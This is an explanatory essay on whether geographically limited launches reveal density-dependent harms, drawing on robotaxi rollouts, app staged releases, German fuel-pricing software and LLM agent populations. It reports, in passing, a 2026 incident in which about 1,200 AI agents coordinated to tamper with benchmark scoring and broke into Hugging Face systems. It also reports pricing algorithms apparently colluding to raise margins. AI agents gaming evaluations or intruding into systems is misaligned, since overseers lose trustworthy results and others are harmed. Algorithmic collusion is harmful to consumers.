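# Geographically limited launches as a safety test for AI products

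## What is a geographically limited launch meant to test?

In a geographically limited launch, a company releases a product in chosen cities, regions or countries before releasing it more widely. Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, have reached the public city by city, and companies that make chatbots, social networks and games often release a new feature in a few countries first. Many companies present the limited launch as a safety measure. If the product has a fault, it hurts people in one place, and the company can fix it before everyone else gets the product.

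This reasoning is convincing for a fault that affects each user separately, such as an app that crashes on a certain phone. It is less convincing for density-dependent harm, whose rate per user changes with the number of other users nearby or connected. Traffic can steer around one stalled robotaxi, but perhaps not around several dozen on the same few streets. A limited launch can reveal such a harm only if it puts enough users together in one place, and limited launches differ greatly in whether they do.

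### Three arrangements that look alike

In a percentage rollout, a developer releases the product to a random share of users everywhere and raises the share in steps. Apple's phased release for app updates takes seven days, reaching 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent of users who have automatic updates switched on, though anyone can download the new version manually at any time. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* describes an Android scheme in which the developer raises the percentage manually and can limit the update to certain countries.

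A saturated test is a launch in which nearly everyone in one place has the product. A thin presence also occupies one place, but only a small share of the people or vehicles there use the product, as with a few dozen robotaxis in a large city. The quantity that separates the arrangements is local density, the share of people, vehicles or firms in a place that use the product. Suppose that a product will eventually have 100 million users, spread evenly over 100 cities:

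| Arrangement | People with the product | Cities | Local density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage rollout at 1% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Saturated test | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 100% |
| Thin presence | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

Only the saturated test reproduces full local density while few people have the product. When the percentage rollout has also reached a million people, they are spread over 100 cities. If a harm requires two users in the same city to run into each other, the saturated city has about 500 billion possible pairs of users, while the rollout's 100 cities have about 5 billion in total. The rollout reaches full local density only on its last day, when all 100 million people have the product and limiting the launch can no longer protect anyone. On Apple's schedule, local density stays at 10 per cent or below for the first four days, then rises from 50 per cent on the sixth day to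 100 per cent on the seventh.

In August 2012, Facebook's director of engineering, Andrew Bosworth, published a post on the company's testing methods, which *Using Social Networks for Testing* (2012) reported that month. Most of the hundreds of tests that Facebook ran each day went to a random sample of people. Some products, however, needed network effects, meaning that their value to one person depends on how many others use them. Facebook's policy was to launch those to "everyone in a specific market, like a whole country". Bosworth's post was about whether products work and hardly mentioned harm, but the same reasoning applies to harm. If a feature does nothing for a user whose friends lack it, a small random sample will also miss any damage the feature does among friends.

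Launching a product to everyone in a place doesn't mean everyone there will use it. A compulsory change comes closest. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2025) announced that the gaming platform had begun to require a facial age check in December 2025 for every user in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands who wanted to chat. A month later, Roblox (2026) put the share of daily users in the three countries who had completed the check at "more than 50%". The gap may be far wider with an optional feature. OpenAI opened group conversations with its chatbot to all logged-in users on four of its plans in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, but *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) gave no figure for how many people used them, so the density of use in those four places is unknown.

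Robotaxi services usually launch with few cars for the area they cover. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg figures for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, which opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026. It had "dozens" of cars in each city and service areas of 50 or 60 square miles, or at most one or two cars per square mile. San Francisco had between three and four per square mile, with more than 1,200 cars over about 330 square miles, and Los Angeles had seven or eight. Tesla has spread its cars even more thinly. In June 2026, about 20 Teslas with no safety monitor on board served the whole Austin metropolitan area, according to *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), a report for a Chinese business newspaper. In October, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) cited a count of 34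 driverless Teslas in a Houston zone that had just expanded from part of the county's northwest to reach downtown.

Waymo's small fleets in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa had carried hundreds of thousands of riders by mid-October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). That much driving is good evidence of how a single car handles local streets, but poor evidence of what happens when many such cars share them. This matters because the fleets will grow. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months.

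### Why New Zealand?

A test market is a place that a company chooses for a limited launch because it wants to learn from it. The place has to be small for the company to saturate it cheaply, and New Zealand has been a favourite for decades. In June 2013, just after Google had released 30 balloons carrying internet transmitters over the South Island, TechCentral ran a news agency report on the country's appeal. Malcolm Fraser, who headed the Future Cities Institute in Auckland, said that a trial costs little in a small market and that a failure there is too far from the major markets to affect them. Facebook had given another reason when it introduced its Timeline profile layout in New Zealand in 2011. New Zealanders write in English, so its staff could read the feedback and make changes quickly.

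Australia attracts companies for much the same reasons. New America's *Australia* (2018) lists a contained, English-speaking user base, a high share of the population on Facebook and a market small enough that lost revenue hardly matters. Sean Rad, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, praised the country for being "far away from everywhere". The same article recalls a 2015 question from the magazine *Fortune* about whether a product has really failed if it fails in Australia and nobody elsewhere hears about it.

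Some of these reasons serve safety better than others. Isolation helps a saturated test, since most of a resident's friends probably live in the same country and so have the product too. The isolation is slightly imperfect because Google assigns Android users to a country by where they registered their account, so a visitor to the test country may lack an app that everyone around them has. A common language helps the company fix problems sooner after users complain. Low cost and little press coverage mainly protect the company. Journalists help expose harms, and a company that picks a place for its obscurity gives up some of that help.

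People who recommend New Zealand and Australia as test markets also disagree about what the countries represent. Candace Kinser, of a New Zealand technology industry group, called her country "a perfect microcosm of a global community" because more than half of Auckland's people are immigrants. The business consultant Michael Silverstein recommended Australia as a "good proxy for white, Christian America". Those are different populations, and neither remark is evidence that a harm would occur at the same rate in the test market as elsewhere.

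### Launches that stay small for other reasons

A company may limit a launch to one area for reasons that have little to do with learning about safety, such as legal requirements. In May 2023, Waymo had tens of thousands of people on its San Francisco waiting list while it awaited the last of the permits it needed to offer a paid service there (Waymo, 2023). In August 2026, it won California's approval to operate across 18 counties, Electrek reported.

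Companies also limit launches because of capacity. More than 150,000 people had joined the waiting list in Los Angeles by August 2024, and Waymo (2024) attributed its pace there to the need to match the supply of vehicles to demand. In *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), Waymo said that tens of thousands of people had signed up in each city and promised to let in "more and more riders" over time. Tesla's fleet is small for a reason closer to safety. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that the company is waiting for the next major version of its driving software before it expands further, according to 刘.

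A limited launch can also serve as marketing. Tesla drew its enlarged Houston zone in the outline of a rocket and announced it with a joke about lift-off, and Lambert called the result a service area "drawn for a meme". Tesla may learn something there, but it did not base the shape on a test plan. Pixel Envy's *Gradual Feature Rollouts Can Generate Positive Press Coverage Despite Little Real-World Availability* reprints a broader complaint by Brian Feldman of *New York* magazine that companies get favourable coverage for features hardly anyone can use yet. One of his examples was the option to unsend messages in Facebook's Messenger, which launched first in Bolivia, Colombia, Lithuania and Poland. Pixel Envy added the example of a Facebook privacy tool available only in Ireland, South Korea and Spain. The post finds no sign of a legal or translation reason for that limit and treats it as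 a real test, though partly one of how much the tool would reduce Facebook's own data gathering.

The simplest way to tell these launches apart is to ask what would make the company expand them. If the company is waiting for a permit, a delivery of new cars or a publicity date, the wider release doesn't depend on safety findings, though the company may still learn something about safety from the launch.

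### Containment and detection

A geographically limited launch can have two safety benefits, containment and detection. Containment means limiting how many people a failure can hurt, whether or not anyone learns from it. Detection means recognising a failure in the test area before wider release. Microsoft says it stages updates to Azure, its cloud computing service, for both purposes: to catch bugs before they reach customers or, if some get past the early stages, to affect as few customers as possible.

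If a product is available only in New Zealand, containment limits the harm from a fault to New Zealanders and the people they deal with, even if nobody notices the fault. This protection lasts only until the release widens. If the company has not detected the fault by then, it ships the fault to everyone, and the limited launch has only delayed the damage. Containment is also weaker inside the test area than it sounds. Halting a staged rollout on Android stops new users from getting the update, but Google warns that those who already have it stay on the faulty version until a corrected one arrives.

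Bosworth's post gives an example of a company doing without either. In about 2011 Facebook redesigned its list of online friends to show only the people each user chatted with most. Employees tried it first, and many hated it. They argued for a month without data to settle the question, and then Facebook released the design to everyone. Users started 9 per cent fewer chats. Eight days after the release, the team added a scroll bar, which took chats to 4 per cent above the original level. Bosworth concluded that Facebook should have tried the design on a small group, so that "only a handful" of users would have had a bad experience. He was surely right about this fault, because each user missed the scroll bar on their own screen, so a small random sample would have detected the problem as well as contained it. With a density-dependent harm, the same sample would limit the number of people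 exposed but could fail to detect the problem.

### Four conditions for a safety test

For a limited launch to work as a safety test, and so to prevent a harm elsewhere, four things have to happen:

1. The harm occurs in the test area.
2. Someone measures it.
3. Someone recognises it in time, before the wider release.
4. The finding changes the wider release.

Each step depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, which is generous, the launch prevents the harm about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

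Local density matters most for whether a harm occurs at all, and Facebook's whole-country launches help with this step. If few people in the launch area use the product, a harm that depends on density may never arise, and the company will then record a clean result that is weak evidence about a fuller launch.

A company that collects feedback only from its users will tend to miss harm to other people. Waymo reported in 2024 that riders in Los Angeles rated their trips above 4.7 out of 5 on average. That is a fair measure of rider satisfaction, but it leaves out the cyclists, bus drivers and ambulance crews who share the road with the cars and don't rate the trips. Harm to such people is a spillover, an effect of one person's use on someone else, which statisticians call interference.

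Recognizing a problem takes time and someone assigned to look for it. Microsoft builds a waiting period into each phase of an Azure update, long enough for most faults to show at small scale, and monitors the system's health throughout so that software can halt or reverse the update. Updates to one Azure service go first to two early-access regions, then to a single pilot region and, after an observation period, to the rest, according to Microsoft's *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances*. Consumer launches can be much faster. OpenAI began its group-chat pilot on 13 November 2025 and announced the worldwide release on 20 November, citing "positive" early feedback and reporting no measure of harm. A week is probably too short to notice that groups of friends are using a feature to bully someone, even if it is long enough to notice that the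 feature is broken.

The last condition is easy to overlook because it concerns the company more than the product. Roblox announced its age checks in three countries and their January extension to the rest of the world in the same post. Publishing the date of the next step makes it awkward for a company to stop, though it doesn't prove that Roblox would have continued after a bad result.

Tinder came closer to meeting all four. It tested Tinder Social, a feature for arranging group dates, on Australian users, and the feature exposed which of a user's Facebook friends were also on Tinder. Users' complaints served in place of a formal measurement. Tinder made the feature opt-in, and Rad said the company released it more widely only once it felt it had dealt with some of the privacy concerns. As New America points out, the change did not help the Australians whose friends had already found their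 profiles.

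## Which harms depend on how many people nearby use a product?

Tinder Social could reveal a person's Tinder use only to Facebook friends who also used Tinder, so it would have exposed hardly anyone in a country where few people had the app. Other harms depend on the number of nearby users in different ways. Users can overload something they share, such as a road. Two users, or two copies of a product, can interact badly. A harm can pass from one user to the next, and people can copy a misuse they have seen others get away with. These harms decline at different rates as the number of nearby users falls, so a launch large enough to reveal one may be far too small to reveal another.

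### Overload of a shared resource

Extra demand on a road or an emergency phone line causes little delay until the total gets close to capacity, and then delays climb steeply. Suppose a town's help desk can deal with 100 requests an hour, and a product would generate 95 an hour if everyone in town used it. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to answer as 1/(100 − *r*) hours, where *r* is the number of requests per hour. The average is 36 seconds at 1 per cent adoption, 69 seconds at 50 per cent, about four minutes at 90 per cent, and twelve minutes at full adoption.

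A company that extrapolated linearly from the first half of this rollout would expect a delay of under two minutes at full adoption, but the actual delay would be seven times as long. If demand at full adoption were 6 per cent higher than forecast, the queue would grow indefinitely.

A small launch can still reveal an overload if the resource is already busy. If other business already brings the same desk 90 requests an hour, the product will overload it at about 11 per cent adoption. Saturating one town tests that town's roads, but not a resource that many towns share. If one team provides remote assistance (answering driverless cars' questions from a distance) to ten cities, a launch in one city won't show how the team copes when all ten are busy.

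### Harms that need two or more users to meet

Suppose that a country has 100 million people, and that a certain harm would occur 10,000 times a year if everyone had the product. The company gives the product to 1 million people, either at random across the country or by saturating one area where they all live. The expected number of incidents per year depends on how many users it takes to cause one:

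| Users needed for one incident | Everyone has the product | Random 1% | One saturated area with 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Three | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

When two people meet, the chance that both have the product is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. For three people it is one in a million, which in this example means one incident per century. In general, if a share *p* of people have the product and an incident needs *k* users, the total number of incidents falls to *p* to the power *k* of what it would be if everyone had the product. The rate per user falls less, to *p* to the power *k* − 1, because the incidents are divided among fewer users. In the saturated area, the rate per user doesn't fall.

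The table assumes that the people in the saturated area are typical of the country and meet only each other. If half of their encounters were with outsiders who lacked the product, the area would see 50 two-user incidents a year instead of 100. The table also assumes that the random users' friends are no more likely than anyone else to have the product. That is roughly true when a company picks users at random, but not when people choose for themselves, because friends tend to make the same choices.

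Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, which record when two phones with the app come close to each other, show how much users cluster. According to *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing* (2021), only about 20 per cent of people in Switzerland used the national app, but around 70 per cent of app users' contacts used it too. With random mixing, both people would have had the app in 4 per cent of encounters (0.2 × 0.2). With the Swiss clustering, the figure is 14 per cent (0.2 × 0.7), three and a half times as many. An opt-in launch can therefore reveal more two-user harm than its average density suggests, so developers should measure the share of users' contacts who also use the product.

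Some harms occur only when a user meets a non-user, such as when a human driver misreads what a driverless car is about to do. If people mix at random and a share *p* of them use the product, such encounters make up 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the total, which is about 2 per cent at 1 per cent adoption, 50 per cent at half adoption and zero at full adoption. A test conducted only at full adoption would miss these harms, even though they would affect everyone during the years in which a product spreads. A company has to monitor partial as well as full adoption to find them.

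### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best field evidence of harm from interactions between copies of a product concerns prices. Neighbouring petrol stations normally compete by undercutting each other. If each station has software that matches any price cut within minutes, neither gains customers by cutting, and both may keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion.

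In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues tested whether this had happened in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German petrol stations must report every price change within a minute. The study used these reports for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, and calculated each station's margin by subtracting taxes and the regional wholesale price from its prices. The average margin was 8.3 cents a litre.

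Nobody publishes a list of which stations use pricing software, so the authors inferred it from pricing behaviour. For each station, they tracked how often it changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to a nearby rival. They found the week with the sharpest lasting break in each series, and classed a station as an adopter if at least two of its three series broke within four weeks of each other. They identified 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed their behaviour in spring or summer 2017. Stations with a break in how often they changed prices went from about six changes a day to nine.

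Stations that adopted the software were in denser areas and faced more competitors than other stations, so a simple comparison of margins could have confused the effects of those differences with the effect of the software. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations of the same brand that had adopted. They argued that a brand's headquarters decides for the whole country, so its choice shouldn't depend on conditions at one station.

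On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent overall. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in their average margin, which suggests that the software was not simply better at predicting demand or following wholesale costs. The authors then looked at postcodes with exactly two stations. Where one of the two adopted, margins did not change measurably. Where both adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent. The rise took time to appear, as these estimated changes in cents per litre show:

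| Time since adoption | One station adopted | Both stations adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 months | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 7–12 months | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Over 12 months | −0.1 | 3.9 |

Only the 3.9 estimate is statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. The paper concludes that margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted. But the estimates climb from the start, so they fit equally well with a gradual rise that was too small to confirm in the first year.

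The stations' pricing behaviour also fits the theory. Where both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price increases. The station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about 10 per cent of days in markets without the software, but practically never did so where both stations had it.

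A randomised trial of the software would probably have missed all of this. If a lottery had given it to 10 per cent of stations, both stations would have had it in only about 13 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets. Another 230 or so would have had one adopter and shown no effect. Averaged over all the markets, margins would have risen by about 0.03 cents a litre. In reality, about 23 per cent of the stations in these markets adopted the software. If they had chosen independently, both stations would have adopted it in roughly 70 markets. The study has about 100 such markets, so adoption was somewhat clustered. Giving the software to every station in one town would have solved the density problem, but a six-month pilot there could still have been inconclusive.

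The 38 per cent estimate is based on only a hundred markets, and its margin of error runs from about 10 to 66 per cent. The estimate has also changed between versions. A 2020 working paper by Assad put it at 28 per cent, and MSI's notice for a talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), put it at 30 per cent. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarised a revised version of their study, which used four markers of adoption instead of three and found a rise of almost 40 per cent in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted. The central pattern has held through each revision, and the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) again found that margins in these small markets rose only if all the stations adopted.

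A more basic problem is that no one observed the software. The authors chose their markers to fit the advertised abilities of a product from a2i Systems, a Danish supplier, but the company told them it had never been active in Germany, although it had advertised otherwise. A station might also look like an adopter because it was reacting to a rival's frequent price changes. The authors think this was uncommon, since only one station showed the break in 390 of the markets. They also couldn't tell whether neighbours used the same supplier, whose software could then have been coordinating both prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers from interacting AI systems, describes the results as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. That is a bit too confident when the algorithms are unknown, though the matched price cuts are hard to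 explain otherwise.

The speed of the change is also puzzling. In the best-known simulation, by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms needed about a million steps to learn to collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that German stations changed their prices about once an hour, a rate at which a million steps would take 114 years. If the stations' software did learn to collude, it must have learned much faster than the simulated algorithms, perhaps by training on past prices. Economists also dispute what the simulations show. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work in which seemingly collusive prices arose because the algorithms had explored too few alternatives.

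The same paper cites a finding by Brown and MacKay that prices rise for all sellers when only some have faster pricing technology. A company that tested only in markets where all sellers had it could miss this harm. People may also stop using the software before any harm builds up. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm, and fewer did so as they gained experience. The paper reports only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion under those conditions.

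### Spread from person to person

Suppose a scam takes over a user's account on a messaging app and sends itself to the user's contacts, who can fall for it only if they have the app too. If everyone has the app, each case causes three more on average. If a random 10 per cent have it, the scam can't reach nine in ten of those contacts on average, so each case causes only 0.3 more. The chain then dies out after an average of about 1.4 cases, including the first (1/(1 − 0.3)).

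The threshold is one third, because at that level of adoption each case causes exactly one more. At 30 per cent, chains average ten cases and still die out. At 40 per cent, each case causes 1.2 more and the fraud can keep growing. If nobody falls for it twice, an outbreak that takes hold there will reach about 31 per cent of users, compared with about 94 per cent at full adoption. A company that widened its launch from 10 to 30 per cent without trouble would have little warning of these larger outbreaks.

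Even above the threshold, a chain of cases can die out by chance. If the number of new cases per case varies randomly around an average of 1.2, following a Poisson distribution, about 69 per cent of chains that start with one person die out. At full adoption, only about 6 per cent do. A company that sees one small incident die out at 40 per cent adoption therefore can't conclude that the next one will.

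This assumes random mixing, a similar number of contacts for everyone, and no spread through people who lack the app. Clustering changes the results more here than it did for pairs, because it can move a product across the threshold. At 20 per cent adoption with random mixing, each case would cause 0.6 more cases and the fraud would die out. If 70 per cent of users' contacts also had the app, as with the Swiss tracing app, each case would cause 2.1 more and the fraud would spread among users. People with very many contacts lower the threshold further, since they are more likely to receive the fraud and can pass it to more people.

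A contact-tracing app's benefit also needs two users, so research on these apps during the pandemic addressed a similar problem. In the model in *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing* (2021), an infection that passes between two app users goes no further. *Flipping the Perspective in Contact Tracing* (2020) estimated that an app's users begin to form a large connected network once adoption exceeds about 3/*d*, where *d* is the number of contacts a typical person has in two weeks. With 100 contacts, the threshold is 3 per cent, and clustering lowers it. A product can therefore link most of its users even when a fairly small share of people use it. Whether a harm spreads along those links depends on how often each contact passes it on. In the fraud example, a person with 300 contacts would pass the harm on to only one in a hundred of them, even at full adoption.

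When nearly everyone in a town uses a product, harms that pass between users spread among residents as fast as they would after a full launch. The harms also stay within the town, provided that the residents' contacts elsewhere don't have the product.

### Misuse that people copy

Misuse can spread in the same way if one person finds a trick, such as a way to stop a driverless car for fun, and others copy it. But people often wait until they have seen several others do something before they try it. Suppose that each user knows 20 people and copies a misuse only after seeing at least three of them do it, and that one user in ten already misuses the product. If everyone has the product, about 32 per cent of users know three or more people who misuse it. If a random 10 per cent of people have it, only about 0.1 per cent do. A tenfold drop in adoption therefore reduces a user's chance of seeing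 enough examples to copy by a factor of about 300.

Geography matters less when people copy from strangers online. People who read a forum for a product's users probably have the product themselves, however few of their neighbours do, so even a 1 per cent rollout can reveal tricks that spread there. The internet also makes a local launch less effective at containing misuse, because users in the test market may spend months discovering a trick and then post it where people elsewhere can learn it before they get the product. Misuse would then start at a higher level in the wider release than it did in the test.

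### Tipping points in groups of language models

If people or machines copy what most of their contacts do, a group can keep to one behaviour until a determined minority reaches a certain size, called the critical mass, and then switch completely. In experiments where groups of people agreed on names for things, the critical mass was about 25 per cent. Estimates from real social changes range from 0.3 to 40 per cent.

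In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with copies of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. In most runs, 24 copies played in random pairs. Each copy picked a name from a list, and gained 100 points if its partner picked the same name or lost 50 points otherwise. It saw only its own last few rounds, and the instructions didn't mention a larger group. The groups still settled on a shared name, usually within 15 rounds.

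The group also had preferences that a single copy did not show. When a Llama 3.1 model from Meta first chose between the letters Q and M, it picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not a statistically significant preference. By the third round M's share was about 56 per cent, because the model reacted differently to the same history of successes and failures depending on which letter was involved. The groups went on to favour M. A developer who tested only one copy's first answer would have missed this preference.

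The researchers then added copies that always gave the other name. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2 per cent, a single copy among 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Below that share, the group settled into a mixed state. One model abandoned its weaker name even when no such copies were added. Because the range is so wide, no fixed level of adoption can be called safe for AI agents in general, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

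The minority's position in the network matters too. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents. They made this practical by using recorded probabilities of how four models choose after each possible history, instead of running the models live. On a network where a few agents had far more links than the rest, the median critical mass was 3 per cent if the minority held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if it was scattered at random and 35 per cent if it held the least-connected ones. A limited launch that leaves out the best-connected users could therefore make a group look much more stable than it is.

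Tests in which any agent can meet any other also often understated how easily a minority can overturn a convention. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a random minority had to make up a median of 26 per cent of a fully mixed group to overturn the weaker convention, but only 10 per cent when each agent had four fixed neighbours. For Llama 3.1's stronger convention, the figure was instead higher with four fixed neighbours, at 31 per cent compared with 24 per cent in a fully mixed group. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the presence of a third convention can also change how large a minority is needed to move a group from one convention to another.

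These are simple word games played by older language models, or by statistical copies of them, so they are much weaker evidence about people than about groups of AI agents. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language models behave inconsistently when they stand in for humans in social simulations. Large groups of agents also exist outside such games. Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files as they worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents can coordinate on something harmful at that scale, but it doesn't show how many agents are needed.

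Some behaviour depends on the total number of agents as well as their density. Passaro and colleagues tested groups of Llama 3.1 agents on several word pairs. With two of the pairs, small groups reached agreement, but groups of 1,000 or more never did. All the agents were copies of the same model and each could meet every other, so local density was 100 per cent at both sizes. A test at full density in a small group would therefore have predicted the wrong outcome for a large one.

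## How large, long and typical must a test area be?

A launch at full local density can still miss a harm. The harm may be too rare to occur during the test, it may occur only in a power cut or a snowstorm and the test may not include one, or it may take longer to develop than the test lasts. The test area may also be unusual, so that even an accurate count of harms there is a poor guide to other places. Adding users makes rare harms easier to detect, but it doesn't make the test more likely to include a snowstorm or make the area more typical.

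### The rule of three

Suppose that a product harms each user independently with probability *p*. The chance that none of *n* users is harmed is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. If this chance is below 5 per cent, a record with no harm would be surprising, so statisticians treat the value of *p* that makes it exactly 5 per cent as an upper limit. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

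*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can be 95 per cent confident only that the death rate is no higher than about one in ten.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a launch will reveal a harm of known frequency. For a harm that strikes one user in a million, the chances are:

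| Users in the test | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

If 100 million people later use the product, it will harm about 100 of them, yet nine times out of ten a test on 100,000 people will have included no such case. A 95 per cent chance of at least one case requires three million users, more than half the population of New Zealand, and the company might never hear about a single case or might put it down to coincidence. If users report only half of the cases, the company needs twice as many users. If it takes three cases to convince anyone that there is a pattern, the company needs about 6.3 million users for the same 95 per cent chance.

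People can easily mistake the upper limit for a forecast. After 100,000 users without a case, the limit is 30 per million, which is thirty times the true rate in this example. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. For instance, a company that compared two products with clean records by their upper limits would always prefer the older one, because more people had used it. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the record with what people already know about the risk.

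The rule also requires independent trials, and 100,000 people doing much the same thing with the same software may provide far fewer than 100,000 of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that test runs are correlated. As successes accumulate, this assessor can eventually become less confident that the failure rate is below a given limit, unless they think the software may have no faults at all. This is plausibly because a very long run without failures begins to suggest that the tests are repeating each other.

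### 275 million miles

In the best-known application of this reasoning, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety (*Driving to Safety*, RAND Corporation, 2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's whole fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

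That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths and so 8.8 billion miles. The distances are much shorter for more common events:

| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
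| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by road testing alone. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation, and thought pilot launches might be an essential step before widespread use.

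The fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That is very close to the RAND figure, but the two aren't equivalent, because Waymo's total includes every driverless mile, whether or not anyone died, and Waymo changed its software and service areas along the way. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) defended the RAND argument against the charge that its assumptions were simplistic, and pointed out that it assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

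The total also combines five metropolitan areas. Phoenix contributed the most, 92.1 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only death rates above about 3.3 per 100 million miles, three times the human average in 2013. For Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the limit would be more than thirty times the human average. A company therefore can't tell from deaths whether its cars are deadlier in one city than in another, and has to rely on more frequent events such as injuries and minor crashes.

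### Shocks that hit a whole city

Miles are a sensible unit for ordinary collisions, because each mile brings a new chance of one. For a shock that hits a whole city at once, such as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a better unit is the city-year, meaning one city watched for one year. If 800 robotaxis are on the road when the traffic lights go out, they all go through the same blackout, so the company has only one observation of a blackout.

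If such a shock comes once per ten city-years on average, a company that watches four cities for a year has a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The rule of three works here too, with city-years in place of users, so the company needs about 30 city-years for a 95 per cent chance. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in ten American cities in early 2026. With ten cities, a company would need about three years to reach 30 city-years.

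Many miles can contain very few city-years. The launches in this table all cover 10 million miles, on the assumption that each car drives 50,000 miles a year:

| Launch | Cars in each city | City-years | Chance of at least one shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city for three months | 800 | 0.25 | 2% |
| One city for a year | 200 | 1 | 10% |
| Four cities for a year | 50 | 4 | 33% |

The four-city launch is the most likely to experience a shock, but it has the fewest cars in each city. If a blackout causes a serious jam only when at least 100 driverless cars get stuck in the same city, the four-city launch could go through several blackouts without revealing that risk. A company with a fixed number of cars has to choose between more cities and more cars in each city.

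Years at low local density therefore provide little testing. Suppose a city's fleet is at 1 per cent of its eventual size in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. If the chance that a shock causes visible trouble is proportional to fleet size, those three years provide as much testing as 0.61 of a year at full size. If the chance rises with the square of fleet size, as it does when trouble requires two of the fleet's cars to meet, they provide as much as 0.26 of a year. If the trouble begins only above 60 per cent, they don't test for it at all, however many passengers the cars have carried.

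City-years are not fully independent either. Neighbouring cities share weather and sometimes a power grid, and a fault in the company's servers can stop its cars everywhere at once. A year of operation in ten cities that depend on the same servers therefore provides only one year of evidence about server failures.

A company can avoid some of the waiting by staging the shock. Engineers can switch off the traffic lights in a simulator as often as they like, but they have to think of the shock first, and the simulated drivers and pedestrians react only in the ways the engineers have programmed.

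### Does a safe year justify a larger fleet?

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale use can settle whether a driverless car is safe enough, but nobody can be confident enough to allow large-scale use without that evidence. Most companies start small and expand after each safe period. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how fast they can expand.

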